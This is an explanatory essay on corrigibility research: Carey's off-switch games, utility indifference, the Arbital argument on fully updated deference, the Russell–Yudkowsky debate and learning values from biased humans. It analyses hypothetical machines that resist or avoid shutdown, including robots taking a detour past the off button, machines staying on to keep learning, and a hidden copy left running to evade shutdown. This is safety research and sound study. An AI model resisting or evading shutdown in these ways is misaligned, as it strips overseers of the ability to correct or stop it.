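Carey then adds a button partway through the gamble, so that the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, before the payoff arrives. A faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth 2 or 54, so it carries on. Under its reward function, a rational human would never order a shutdown, so the robot concludes that the order is one of her rare random ones. The deference theorem relied on the human's decision carrying information about the action's value. Here the faulty robot considers a shutdown order equally unlikely under both values of θ, so it learns nothing from the order, and the game still has a negative value.

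If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, the human can order the safe option every time and shut down any robot that gambles anyway. Correct robots then earn her 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. If she uses what she knows about θ and allows the gamble whenever θ is 0, she gets 1.45, almost as much as with robots that never have the error.

But this works only if the robot has to pass through the state where the human can shut it down. Carey's next game adds a detour that leads to the gamble without passing through that state and carries no penalty. The robot knows that it is hard-coded to obey and that the human might order a shutdown by accident. It puts the chance of such an accident below 0.25%, so it expects to gain less than 0.07 from the detour. Because there is no penalty, even that small gain is enough for the robot to take it. The human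 then never gets to shut down a faulty robot, and the value of the game falls back to −1.05.

### Paying the robot to shut down

One possible patch is to reward the robot for shutting down. In the published version of the paper, Carey sets this reward at 100, more than the robot could get in any other way. Both faulty and correct robots then go to the button and shut themselves down, so the game is worth zero to the human.

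Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward for shutting down more carefully. A robot that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing, so it should have no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. This suits Carey's faulty robot because it does not require the robot to learn anything from the shutdown order. Hadfield-Menell drew a related contrast on AXRP, saying that the indifference result of Soares and colleagues applies to agents that cannot acquire more information about utility, whereas the off-switch game assumes that agents can.

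Carey tests a simple form of utility indifference, in which the compensating reward equals what the robot expects once it has reached the button. An accidental shutdown no longer lowers the robot's reward, so its choice depends on whether the detour itself raises or lowers that reward. If the detour lowers it by 0.01, the robot goes past the button and the human can stop it, so the strategy worth 0.9 works again. If the detour raises it by 0.01, a faulty robot takes the detour and the game's value is negative. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, because the robot might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources.

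The designers could instead set the compensating reward equal to what the robot would expect from avoiding shutdown altogether, including by the detour. But a robot that is exactly indifferent often has no preferred action. If the designers broke ties by having it defer to the human, it would defer every time shutdown was possible, because it would always be indifferent in those cases. That would defeat the purpose of letting it use its own judgement. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

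Carey matches the failures to four requirements for corrigibility:

| Requirement | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The robot has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button | A button without hard-coded obedience |
| It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button | A free detour, or utility indifference with a detour that gains 0.01 |
| It has no incentive to press the button itself | A reward of 100 for shutting down |
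| It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown orders | A free detour, or utility indifference with a detour that gains 0.01 |

The last row is based on Carey's point that taking the detour is equivalent to the robot removing the parts of itself that carry out the shutdown order. A robot that would do this has no reason to preserve those parts in an agent it builds.

These are four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a utility function. The fifth is that the agent should do its normal task if nobody presses the button. No robot in Carey's paper violates all four, and some of the failures result from attempts to fix others.

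### A missing reward function

Carey adapts a model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). That paper proves that a robot which infers the human's preferences and acts on them gets at least as much reward, on average, as one that follows every order. The proof requires the robot's posterior, meaning its probabilities over θ after it has seen the evidence, to be correct. Carey says this premise fails when the prior or the reward function contains an error, which is why the theorem doesn't apply to these games.

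That diagnosis fits an error in the prior better than it fits the sign error. A faulty robot would gamble even if it knew θ exactly, and it lacks the true reward function. When θ is 1, the gamble is actually worth −50, but the robot considers only the values 2 and 54. When θ is 0, the correct and faulty functions both give 2, so the true value is among the robot's candidates and its gamble does no harm. All the losses in these games therefore come from cases where realizability fails.

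The faulty robot would have stopped when ordered to shut down if it had given the sign error a probability of just 0.4%, because it expects the human to give random orders very rarely. A defender of assistance games could therefore blame the failure on the robot's narrow prior instead of on the principle of learning from people.

Carey answers that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter. They can easily include the possibility of a sign error once someone has thought of it, but a wrong prior or a badly chosen discount rate can cause similar failures. Designers will also have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and still let the robot learn the important parameters in any future situation where its values might diverge from its operators'.

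### Robots that do not know what people care about

Milli and colleagues had already studied a less extreme error, in which the robot's list of things people care about is too short or too long. In each round of their experiments, the human orders the robot to take one of ten actions, though not always the best one. Ten numbers, called features, describe each action, and θ gives the weight she puts on each feature. The robot estimates her weights from her orders so far and takes the action that scores highest on its estimate. Milli and colleagues measure how often it follows her order and how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys.

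With the right features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. Its extra reward over simple obedience rose to the maximum possible. It learned more slowly from a more erratic human but eventually gained more, since she made more mistakes for it to correct.

Milli and colleagues then changed the features available to the robot. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than one with the correct features and still reached the maximum extra reward. When they removed relevant features, it obeyed less often than it should have and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

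On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave Facebook as a practical example of missing features. He said its systems have features for how much people engage with the site but none for how much they regret it. Such a system would treat a user's request for fewer engaging posts as a mistake. He attributed many theoretical and observed failures of AI systems to missing features, and said companies take a long time to discover these gaps and add measurements to fill them.

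A human's order can suggest to a robot that its list of features is too short. Suppose the robot has three actions, with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever weights the human gives these features, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one. If she orders the middle one, either she has made a mistake or she cares about something that the robot does not represent.

Milli and colleagues build a check on this idea using a robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the human's orders most probable and ignoring any prior. They prove that if the robot suitably limits the size of the weights, it follows the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best. So if orders that no weights can explain are rare, a robot with the right features should nearly always follow a first order.

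For an initial period, ten rounds in the experiment, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if it had seen only that order. If it would have disobeyed too often, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. Robots with missing features did better with the check than without it, and robots with the full list did equally well either way.

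The check relies on a property of maximum likelihood, and Milli and colleagues did not know of a similarly simple one for the optimal Bayesian robot. The check also runs only once, so it cannot detect a feature that starts to matter after the initial period.

Carey has a counterexample in which the robot passes the check and remains dangerous. In each round, the human can order a good action or a bad one. The robot's world model represents both as the same action, and whenever the robot tries to perform that action, it performs the bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, so the robot, as far as it can tell, predicts her orders perfectly. It then starts acting on its own judgement and performs the bad action indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if the good action is shutdown.

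This supports Carey's broader claim that a robot protected against some errors remains incorrigible with respect to the others, but it does not refute Milli and colleagues, who offered the check as a way to detect missing features. Blind obedience would not help either, because this robot cannot tell the order to shut down from other orders.

### How much has to work

In a reply under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave considered misspecification a real problem but wrote that "every method can fail if you implement it wrongly", though some are more fragile than others. Gleave thought this helped explain why Carey's paper had not led people to give up on CIRL.

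Carey agrees that a shutdown button can't work unless some part of the system works, but disagrees about how much has to be right. Operators need the button most when a system is ignoring them because something else has failed. In the off-switch game, whether the robot stops depends on its prior and its reward function, which are the parts most likely to have failed in that situation.

Hadfield-Menell's view is closer to Carey's than his work on the off-switch theorem might suggest. AXRP host Daniel Filan told him he was nervous about a robot that decides whether to obey each shutdown order, and would prefer a robot that simply complies. Hadfield-Menell replied that the right choice depends on how well the designers have identified the relevant features. If they have done this well, as he presumed they could for a self-driving car, the robot should evaluate its orders, because a passenger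 who suddenly has to take control may drive worse than the car. If they have not, the robot should generally defer to people, at least for a long initial period, because a robot with missing features can be "confidently wrong".

This is sensible advice for designers who know that their list might be incomplete. Carey's sign error is harder to guard against because nobody involved suspects it. The robot can't always resolve the matter itself, either. When Filan asked whether the robot could tell a person's mistake from a gap in its own features, Hadfield-Menell said that in at least some cases it could not.

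He also described inverse reward design, in which the robot treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they want. In his example, the designers write a reward function for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach pots of gold, and then someone deploys the robot in Hawaii, where there is lava. The training area had no lava, so no value the designers assigned to it would have changed the robot's behavior there. The robot can infer that they probably did not think about lava, and should treat lava's value as unknown.

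If the robot maximises expected reward, it may drive through the lava even when it is uncertain about lava's value, because lava could turn out to be very good. Hadfield-Menell made the robot risk-averse, but found that he then had to specify what it should do when it was too uncertain to judge, so designers still have to choose a safe fallback. Inverse reward design might help with Carey's gamble if the gamble had never come up in training, since the robot would then have reason to doubt the value it assigned to the gamble. But the code that draws this inference could also contain a sign error.

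Carey would rather reduce the number of parts that have to be right. The paper calls for a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could ideally verify rigorously, and sets three demands for the system around it:

- The module can override the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
- The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

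Shutdown safeguards should hold even when the reward function, the prior or the set of available actions is wrong. In 2017, MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Carey's work, likewise argued that a system that learns its utility function still needs other safeguards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* later proposed a shutdown design that separates deference and access to the off switch from the task reward.

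Verifying the module would meet only the first demand. The robot that took the detour had working shutdown code but avoided the state in which that code would run. Whether a robot has a reason to avoid that state depends on its reward function, which the module is supposed to protect against. The reward of 100 for shutting down removed that reason, but it made correct robots shut down too. Under utility indifference, the robot still had a reason to take the detour whenever it brought even a small gain.

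Carey nevertheless ends by saying it seems "quite feasible" that systems meeting these demands could be described in a CIRL framework. Carey does not reject CIRL, and uses a modified version of it to represent a wrong reward function, but objects to relying on the robot's uncertainty about θ in place of a working shutdown button.

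## The problem of fully updated deference

Carey's faulty robots resist shutdown because of a mistake in their reward function, but fully updated deference is a problem even for a machine whose code does exactly what its designers intended. If a machine accepts shutdown only because people know more about its goal than it does, it has a reason to learn what they know and to stay on while it learns. The usual statement of this argument is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website of alignment explainers. MIRI used it against CHAI's assistance games.

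### Learning first

In an invented example, a town gives a machine an empty valley to develop. The machine's goal is to put the valley to the use the town wants, and it assigns equal probability to forest, farmland and housing. The score is the share of the valley put to that use, from 0 to 1, and nobody can undo finished development. The machine can develop the whole valley. The townspeople know what they want, but could develop only half without the machine. If the machine watches them first, it will learn what they want, but floods will ruin a tenth of the land in the meantime.

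| What the machine does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Picks one use and develops the valley now | 1/3 |
| Lets the town switch it off and do the work | 0.5 |
| Stays on, watches the town, then develops the valley | 0.9 |

Being switched off is better than acting now. The townspeople are slower, but they put all their work into the right use, whereas the machine has only a one in three chance of choosing it. Giving each use a third of the valley would also score 1/3. If these were the only options, the machine would let the town switch it off. But watching first is better than both, because the town's only advantage was knowing the right use, and the machine can learn that.

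Arbital's version has three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and no outcome that is close to the best for all of them. The machine believes that people know which one is correct and that whatever they would do on their own scores fairly well by it. It has started to optimise U₁ when it sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It infers that U₁ is wrong and now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. It could carry on regardless, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, aim for the best average of the two, or shut down. Shutting down beats aiming for the average if

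½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Here m is the outcome the machine would reach by optimising the average, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would reach in the two cases. People can satisfy this condition even if they are much less capable than the machine, because they can aim at one target while the machine has to hedge.

Hedging sometimes works well. If the machine in the valley ruled out forest, it could use half the land for farms and half for housing, which would score 0.5, the same as leaving the work to the town. Arbital acknowledges this with an example about paperclips and staples, but answers that a realistic machine would consider far more than three possibilities. With 1,000 possible uses for the valley, an even split would score 0.001, and townspeople who developed 1% of the land would score higher.

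The argument for deference fails once Arbital adds a sixth option, in which the machine avoids shutdown, gathers all the evidence it can, and then optimises whatever it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised the same possibility at the end of their off-switch paper. Having many candidates makes hedging worse, but it does not help people against a machine that can find out which candidate is right.

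This depends on how capable the machine is. Suppose it could develop only a fraction k of the land that survives the floods. Watching first would be worth 0.9k, which exceeds 0.5 only if k is more than 5/9. For a machine about as productive as the town, watching would be worth 0.45, so it would prefer to be switched off. Uncertainty therefore produces deference most reliably in machines that are not much better than people at the task, which are also the machines people could most easily do without.

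### When the true values are missing

So far, the machine's refusal to shut down is good for the town, which gets 0.9 instead of 0.5. Townspeople who understood the situation would leave the machine on. The refusal is dangerous only if the machine can learn everything available to it and still be wrong.

Suppose the town wants a wetland, which is not on the machine's list. The townspeople dig ponds and plant willows along the banks. Of the three candidates, forest fits this behaviour best, so the machine becomes confident that they want a forest, drains the ponds and plants trees across the whole valley. It expects a score of 0.9, but the result is worth 0 to the town. If the machine had let them switch it off, they would have had half a valley of wetland, worth 0.5 to them. Watching for longer would not have helped, as with the owner who wanted cocoa.

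Arbital puts this more generally. Let T be the utility function that the machine would have after updating on all the evidence it can reasonably get. The machine averages over any uncertainty that no evidence can resolve, so T works as a single fixed utility function. A machine that expects to end up with T has the same reasons to resist shutdown as a machine that had T from the start. It also has a reason to stop people from editing its learning rule, since a different rule would lead to something other than T.

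The designers' own doubts determine how much the off switch matters to them. In the example, suppose they assign probability m to the town's true wishes being missing from the list, in which case the machine's plan is worth nothing. Leaving the machine on is then worth 0.9(1 − m), so they should want to switch it off if m is above 4/9. If a wrong plan would instead do lasting harm worth −10, they should want to switch it off if m is above about 3.7%. The machine would calculate that it should stay on whatever the value of m, because it assigns the missing candidate a probability of zero.

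### Resisting before the learning is finished

The problem can begin before the machine finishes learning, so designers cannot count on a long safe period while it learns. The machine in the valley has learned nothing yet, but it already prefers to stay on, because it can start today on a plan worth 0.9. It does not yet know which use it will settle on, but it knows that it will settle on one and will need to be running when it does.

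Arbital likewise argues that if people can foresee that the machine will eventually want to run things without interference, a sufficiently intelligent machine can too, and will act now as if it had already reached that conclusion. The article suggests that good human-level reasoning, or perhaps even less, would be enough for this.

During this period, such a machine may be hard to tell apart from a corrigible one until someone tries to switch it off. It asks questions, watches what people do and avoids steps it cannot undo, because all of that helps it learn.

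### Keeping the machine from learning

If the prospect of learning is the problem, designers could try to make the machine believe that it cannot learn. Arbital argues that this also removes its reason to defer. In the valley, being switched off was worth 0.5 because the machine expected the townspeople to plant forest if they wanted forest and build houses if they wanted houses. Anyone watching could then tell which they wanted. Their behaviour would reveal nothing only if they did the same thing whatever they wanted, such as dividing their half of the valley equally among the three uses. Being switched off would then be worth 1/6, less than the 1/3 the machine can get by dividing the whole valley the same way.

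This argument may have a gap. People's behaviour might become informative only after the machine is off, for example if the town put off deciding what it wanted until it controlled the valley. The machine could then learn what the town wanted only by giving up the chance to act on it. A clever machine might get round this by leaving a hidden copy running while the original hardware goes off, which Arbital lists among the ways to evade shutdown.

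Designers could also give the machine uncertainty that is unrelated to human behaviour. It would then have no reason to defer to people, even at the start. Once it had exhausted the evidence, it would act on the average of its remaining candidate objectives.

The Arbital article instead calls for a machine that believes it will reach wrong conclusions about its own goal however it reasons, that people would do better, and that their attempt to switch it off is evidence of this. The machine would have to keep believing this after taking the attempt into account, which is the difficult part because ordinary decision-makers update on new evidence and then trust the result. The article compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a person must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has announced that whichever they choose will be wrong. Some nonstandard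 decision theories can represent this situation. The article presents this as a lead for further research and does not claim that any of these theories would make a machine accept shutdown.

### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

In 2022, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explained the argument to a wider audience and published replies from Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post's example is a machine that is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips or staples and unsure only about details such as the colour.

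Russell thought this misunderstood the proposal, because a machine could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He had in mind a machine that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, choosing cautious actions, asking permission and observing more. He thought everybody already accepted the basic idea that a machine with a fixed, known utility function will resist shutdown.

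Russell also considered a prior that excludes the truth but contains a function that is 0.1% off, meaning that a machine maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. He thought that would probably still be far better than anything people could achieve unaided.

This is a good reply if the error is that small when measured by the outcome. But a function can be nearly right by other measures and still lead to disaster. It might match people's judgments of 999 of every 1,000 possible plans and give its highest score to the one plan they would hate, which a maximiser would then choose. Russell's definition rules this case out, so how reassuring his reply is depends on how likely it is that designers can write a prior containing a function that is close in his sense.

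The post overstates the opposite case by claiming that the same considerations apply to a machine whose values differ from ours by 0.1%. Arbital lists several situations in which a small difference need not cause a conflict. For instance, the best outcome might be the same under both sets of values, or the machine might lose more by fighting people than it could gain.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would end so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about. He added that a machine stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. Since it can predict that point, it "will act to defend itself now". His reply depends mostly on the claim about learning rules, which he asserted without proving. Arbital's support for the claim is that, as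 of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed under criticism.

Russell objected to the suggestion that learning values only moves the problem up a level. Someone who cannot work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write an algorithm that does it and prove the algorithm correct. By the critics' reasoning, he said, none of computer science would count as progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, and that finding one would bring people closer to a sovereign, a machine that acts on its own estimate of what is good and is not meant to need correction. But he argued that it would not bring them closer to a machine they could switch off. Even a perfect rule would give them a sovereign instead, and if they left out one line of the rule, the machine would not let them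 add it.

Russell's last reply applied the off-switch game to the sixth option, treating "do nothing and keep observing" as the machine's proposed action. If that is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object. If it might do harm, say because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the machine cannot be sure people will allow it, so it should announce the plan and let them decide.

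The theorem supports Russell as long as the person at the switch is rational and well informed, and the machine has the right candidates. In the original valley example, a rational, well-informed town would prefer 0.9 to 0.5 and would not press the switch. If the town did press it, either the town or the machine would have made a mistake, and a machine with the right candidates and a good human model could weigh the two possibilities. A machine that has never considered a wetland can only conclude that the town made the mistake, just as Carey's robot dismissed its shutdown order as random. The off-switch theorem and the Arbital argument can therefore both be right, because the theorem's assumptions rule out the failure that the Arbital argument describes. The post reached a similar view, that the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

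### Whether deference is the real problem

Ivan Vendrov, who defended the uncertainty approach against this argument, reported that almost none of the alignment researchers he knew considered the approach promising, and that their most common reason was fully updated deference. He thought this was the wrong reason. He argued that the problem combines two others, a misspecified prior and the competitive disadvantage of building machines that keep accurate, well-calibrated beliefs.

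Vendrov began by setting the prior aside. Any advocate of the approach would agree that the prior must give the true utility function a positive probability. In principle, this is easy with a Solomonoff prior, which covers every utility function that a computer program can express and favours shorter programs. Reasoning with it might be hopelessly difficult in practice, but he considered that a separate problem.

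Assuming the truth is on the list, he asked whether the machine is right that shutting it down would be bad for people. If it is right, there is no failure to explain. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake, and more capable machines should make fewer mistakes. He raised an objection to this last step based on competitiveness. Developers might select systems for their power to act instead of the accuracy of their beliefs, and so end up with machines that are both very capable and badly mistaken. He took this objection seriously, but said that people should argue it on its own terms because it has little to do with deference.

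The split helps locate the disagreement, but the prior is harder to set aside than Vendrov's argument suggests. Even with a list of every possible utility function, the machine still needs a model of the human, and if that model is wrong, more evidence can lead it to the wrong utility function. This would not count as a mistake under the machine's own model, since it would be interpreting the evidence exactly as its designers specified. Whether anyone can write a good enough prior and human model is a question for research on learning from people whose errors are unknown.

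The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the deference argument was a good one if people understood its purpose. Many researchers expect that no available procedure would learn the right values even from unlimited data, so they hope corrigibility will let people correct a machine whose values are wrong. The argument shows that uncertainty about utility does not give people that ability. Once the machine has used all the evidence, whether its values are right depends on the learning procedure, so a designer who relies on uncertainty still has to solve value learning.

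Christiano wrote that somebody might remain optimistic because the point at which the evidence runs out might be far away, or because the other difficulties of value learning might be manageable. He understood Russell to believe that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that people would always have a model of human values good enough for the machines of the day. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a stopgap for a short period, or if AI did much of the cognitive science. He also thought that a machine might learn corrigibility directly, as one of the things people want from it. Fully updated deference might then not matter much, though uncertainty about reward would not be the reason.

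Vendrov agreed with most of this and thought they still differed mainly over how to explain the issue. He wanted to point people straight to the difficulty of modelling human error, because corrigibility does not fit neatly into the CIRL framework and arguing about it tends to confuse people. Both also thought CIRL may be better understood as a precise statement of the alignment problem than as a method for solving it.

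### Whether an assistant should always obey

Rohin Shah, who has published research on learning preferences, questioned whether a good assistant should accept every shutdown order. An angry toddler may wish that its parents were dead, but parents who cared perfectly about the toddler would not grant the wish. Shah was also untroubled by the idea that an assistant eventually optimises a fixed reward. He suggested that people distrust fixed rewards because they expect to write them down wrongly, whereas an assistant with the right reward space and human model would take great care to get the reward right.

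He illustrated how much care that might be. A superintelligent assistant could have billions of years in which to do good, so a delay of a thousand years would use up at most about a millionth of that time. If it learned one more bit of information about human values during the delay, and this had a better than one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything it did afterwards, waiting would be worth it. On this view, a machine would usually spend a very long time checking before it did anything irreversible.

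But the machine that leaves out wetlands would make the same calculation, observe the town for a thousand years and assign ever higher probability to forest. Shah said that he was describing a machine whose designers had specified everything correctly, and that nobody knows how to do this. He also agreed with a critic that an assistant nobody can switch off leaves less room for error.

Shah was less sure that small errors would lead to catastrophe. A machine would have to misread a great deal of evidence to miss that people do not want to be murdered. His critic worried about machines that learn only from what people do in pursuit of their goals, because everyday behavior reveals very little about which distant futures people would find horrifying. Shah replied that any realistic system would also learn from what people say, and that people can tell it which futures are terrible. This makes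 the most horrifying failures less likely, but it helps less with values that people have never thought to put into words.

In Hadfield-Menell's AXRP interview, Daniel Filan suggested that a machine learning from human behaviour must eventually learn all it can, and would then be in the situation Soares and colleagues had described, with no further information about utility available. Hadfield-Menell replied that this is not necessarily so if people's preferences drift. He added that if the designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty was truly gone, people would no longer need an off switch.

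If people's preferences drift, the machine always has more to learn. The town may want forest this year and farmland in ten years. But the machine can learn about the change while running, so drift gives it a lasting reason to pay attention to people without giving it a reason to let them switch it off. The machine also needs a correct model of how preferences change, which its designers could get wrong.

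Hadfield-Menell raised another reason why the learning might never be complete. People have to spend time and mental effort working out what they want, and a machine that cares about them should take that into account. The best strategy may therefore leave some of their values unidentified. Yudkowsky's point about exploration applies here, because a machine can stop looking and act before it is certain. Still, a machine with some uncertainty left can learn something new from a shutdown order, which the fully updated machine could not.

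He acknowledged that the assumptions behind these models are unclear. He concluded that it is "probably a mistake" to build systems that behave, in the limit, as fully rational agents, and he expected managing goals to become as important to AI as pursuing them. This is a substantial concession to the critics, because the off-switch theorem's guarantee depends on full rationality.

### Replies from 2025

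The argument resurfaced in December 2025 in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post criticising Christiano's idea that a nearly corrigible machine would help people make it more corrigible. The post describes MIRI's original aim as a machine that understands it may be flawed and keeps this understanding as it learns. A toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs is easy to write, but a realistic machine would have to remain unsure about parts of its own reasoning while routinely becoming sure of other things, which the post describes as an impressive feat that nobody has achieved.

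In the comments, a reader asked why a machine that updates its model of what people want whenever they correct it does not already count as corrigible. The post's author answered that the behaviour is corrigible but the mechanism behind it is not, because the behaviour stops being corrigible after some number of updates. The reader objected that a Bayesian is always correctable, since however confident the evidence has made it, an equal amount of opposing evidence will undo that confidence. The reader also argued that a good approximate reasoner should start looking for new hypotheses after about 30 bits of opposing evidence, which is equivalent to seeing an event it had given about a one-in-a-billion chance. A machine that didn't would reason worse than a human and therefore, the reader hoped, not be very dangerous.

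Under Bayes' rule, the expected change in a Bayesian's confidence is zero. The reader was therefore wrong to claim that the next update always has a 50% chance of lowering it, however confident the Bayesian is. If a machine is 99% sure of something and is about to see decisive evidence, it sees a 99% chance that it will become certain and a 1% chance that it will find out it was wrong. As it grows more confident, it expects correction less often.

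The suggestion about new hypotheses is more interesting because it goes beyond Bayesian updating. A strict Bayesian can never add wetlands to its list, but a machine that invented new candidates whenever the old ones predicted badly might. How well this would work depends on how surprising the machine finds a shutdown order. If it thinks people press the switch by mistake one time in a hundred, a single press carries less than 7 bits of surprise, and five independent presses would carry more than 30. But the presses may not be independent. If the machine thinks the town is confused about forestry, it will expect the same confusion tomorrow, so the fifth press will add little surprise.

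The post's author replied that the reader had misunderstood, and pointed to the problem of fully updated deference. The reader already knew the argument and thought it set an impossible standard, because any rational agent that let people keep changing their minds would eventually conclude that they were confused. That objection is fair if people keep giving contradictory instructions, but the town that wanted a wetland never contradicted itself, and the machine still stopped deferring to it.

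Other recent work bases deference on more than uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert a goal into one that accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference lexicographically above the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses a lexicographic ranking, and suggests that the shutdown problem is a more tractable starting point than alignment as a whole.

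That last paper also identifies a source of conflict that the valley example leaves out. Assistance games let the machine form its own beliefs about the world and learn only people's tastes from their behaviour, so two parties with identical tastes can disagree about a plan because they expect different results from it. The town might want to switch the machine off because it thinks a dam upstream is about to burst, even though the machine has correctly learned which kind of valley the town wants.

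The table below shows what happens once the machine has learned all it can. The outcome depends on whether its prior included people's true values and whether people still want to shut it down.

| | People no longer want to shut it down | People still want to shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| **True values in the prior** | If the human model is also right, the machine does what they want and nobody needs the switch. | The machine may refuse. This helps people if they are mistaken, as in Shah's toddler case, and harms them if they know a fact that it has wrongly dismissed. |
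| **True values not in the prior** | Either the machine's values are close enough to serve people well, as Russell hopes, or people have not yet noticed the error. | The machine takes the order for a mistake and carries on. People need the switch, and the machine's uncertainty gives it no reason to let them use it. |

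## Learning values from people whose errors are unknown

The machine in the valley failed because its list of candidates left out wetlands. A machine that learns from behaviour also needs an accurate model of human decisions, which is at least as hard to supply, since decades of research have not produced one. Realizability therefore requires the machine's hypotheses to include the true reward function paired with a true account of how people act on it.

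### What a correct model guarantees

The standard human model, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

An action's value includes the value of what it leads to later. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she approaches perfect rationality. (The off-switch paper used β for the opposite quantity, irrationality.) If coffee is worth 1 more than tea to the kitchen robot's owner, a β of about 2.2 means she chooses coffee on nine mornings in ten, as the robot expected.

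A correct model of how people choose comes with a strong guarantee. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that if people really are Boltzmann-rational, a machine that assumes so will learn a reward function that ranks every possible policy as the true one does. The off-switch theorem also relies on a correct human model. But even with a correct model, the learned reward function is guaranteed to be right only in the environment where the machine observed people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if actions start to have different effects, optimising the learned reward function may lead to the wrong behaviour.

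Real people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Rohin Shah gave Filan the example of someone who would rather have two chocolates in 31 days than one in 30, but who takes the single chocolate when the thirtieth day arrives. Suppose she wants to wait but gives in ten times. A machine that starts from even odds and assumes people follow their preference nine times in ten will put the odds that she prefers the single chocolate at 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Under Boltzmann rationality, a repeated mistake can only be a series of random errors or what the person wanted, and each repetition makes chance a less plausible explanation.

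### Separating what people want from how they err

The machine could try to learn people's errors along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle both. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour and so contains all her rationality and all her biases. The machine sees only the behaviour. If the kitchen robot's owner takes down the coffee tin every morning, each of these descriptions fits her perfectly:

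| Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Picks the option with the highest reward |
| −1 | +1 | Picks the option with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Picks coffee whatever the rewards are |

The same trick works for any behaviour and any reward function. Watching the person for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine knows the person's behaviour perfectly. The machine also cannot guarantee low regret (the reward it forgoes by not acting optimally). Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible.

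When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Reversing both adds only two minus signs to the program, so the hypothesis that the owner hates coffee and always picks what she hates is about as simple as the hypothesis that she likes it.

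They argue that descriptions like the last row are simpler than the sensible one. Any description that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the last row contains little else. A sensible description also has to record which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. For instance, in experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible planner would have to get the size of each effect right. The claim that the sensible description is longer remains a conjecture. The result about minus signs does not depend on that conjecture, but it does assume a programming language in which reversing a sign takes little code.

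This weakens Vendrov's suggestion that a Solomonoff prior could in principle handle misspecification. If such a prior were extended to cover every computable planner as well as every computable utility function, it would include the true pair but also its reverse. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation could change their relative odds. The machine might therefore not learn what people want, even though realizability would hold.

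Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Designers cannot learn these assumptions from observation, but people seem to share many of them, since they judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree.

Paul Christiano made a similar point with what he called the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete record of what she would do in any situation. He argued that even this is hard. The record is enough to imitate her perfectly, but doing better than she does requires knowing which of her actions are mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans likewise warned that a misspecified model can predict behaviour well and still contain the wrong values, so good predictions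 are weak evidence that the values are right.

### An attempt to learn the errors

Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tested this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They simulated biased people moving around small grid worlds. One neural network modelled the planner in all the grids, and the learning algorithm fitted it together with the reward functions. As Shah told Filan, the network and the inferred rewards together reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were close to arbitrary. A machine that optimised them earned about zero on average, as it would have by optimising a random reward function.

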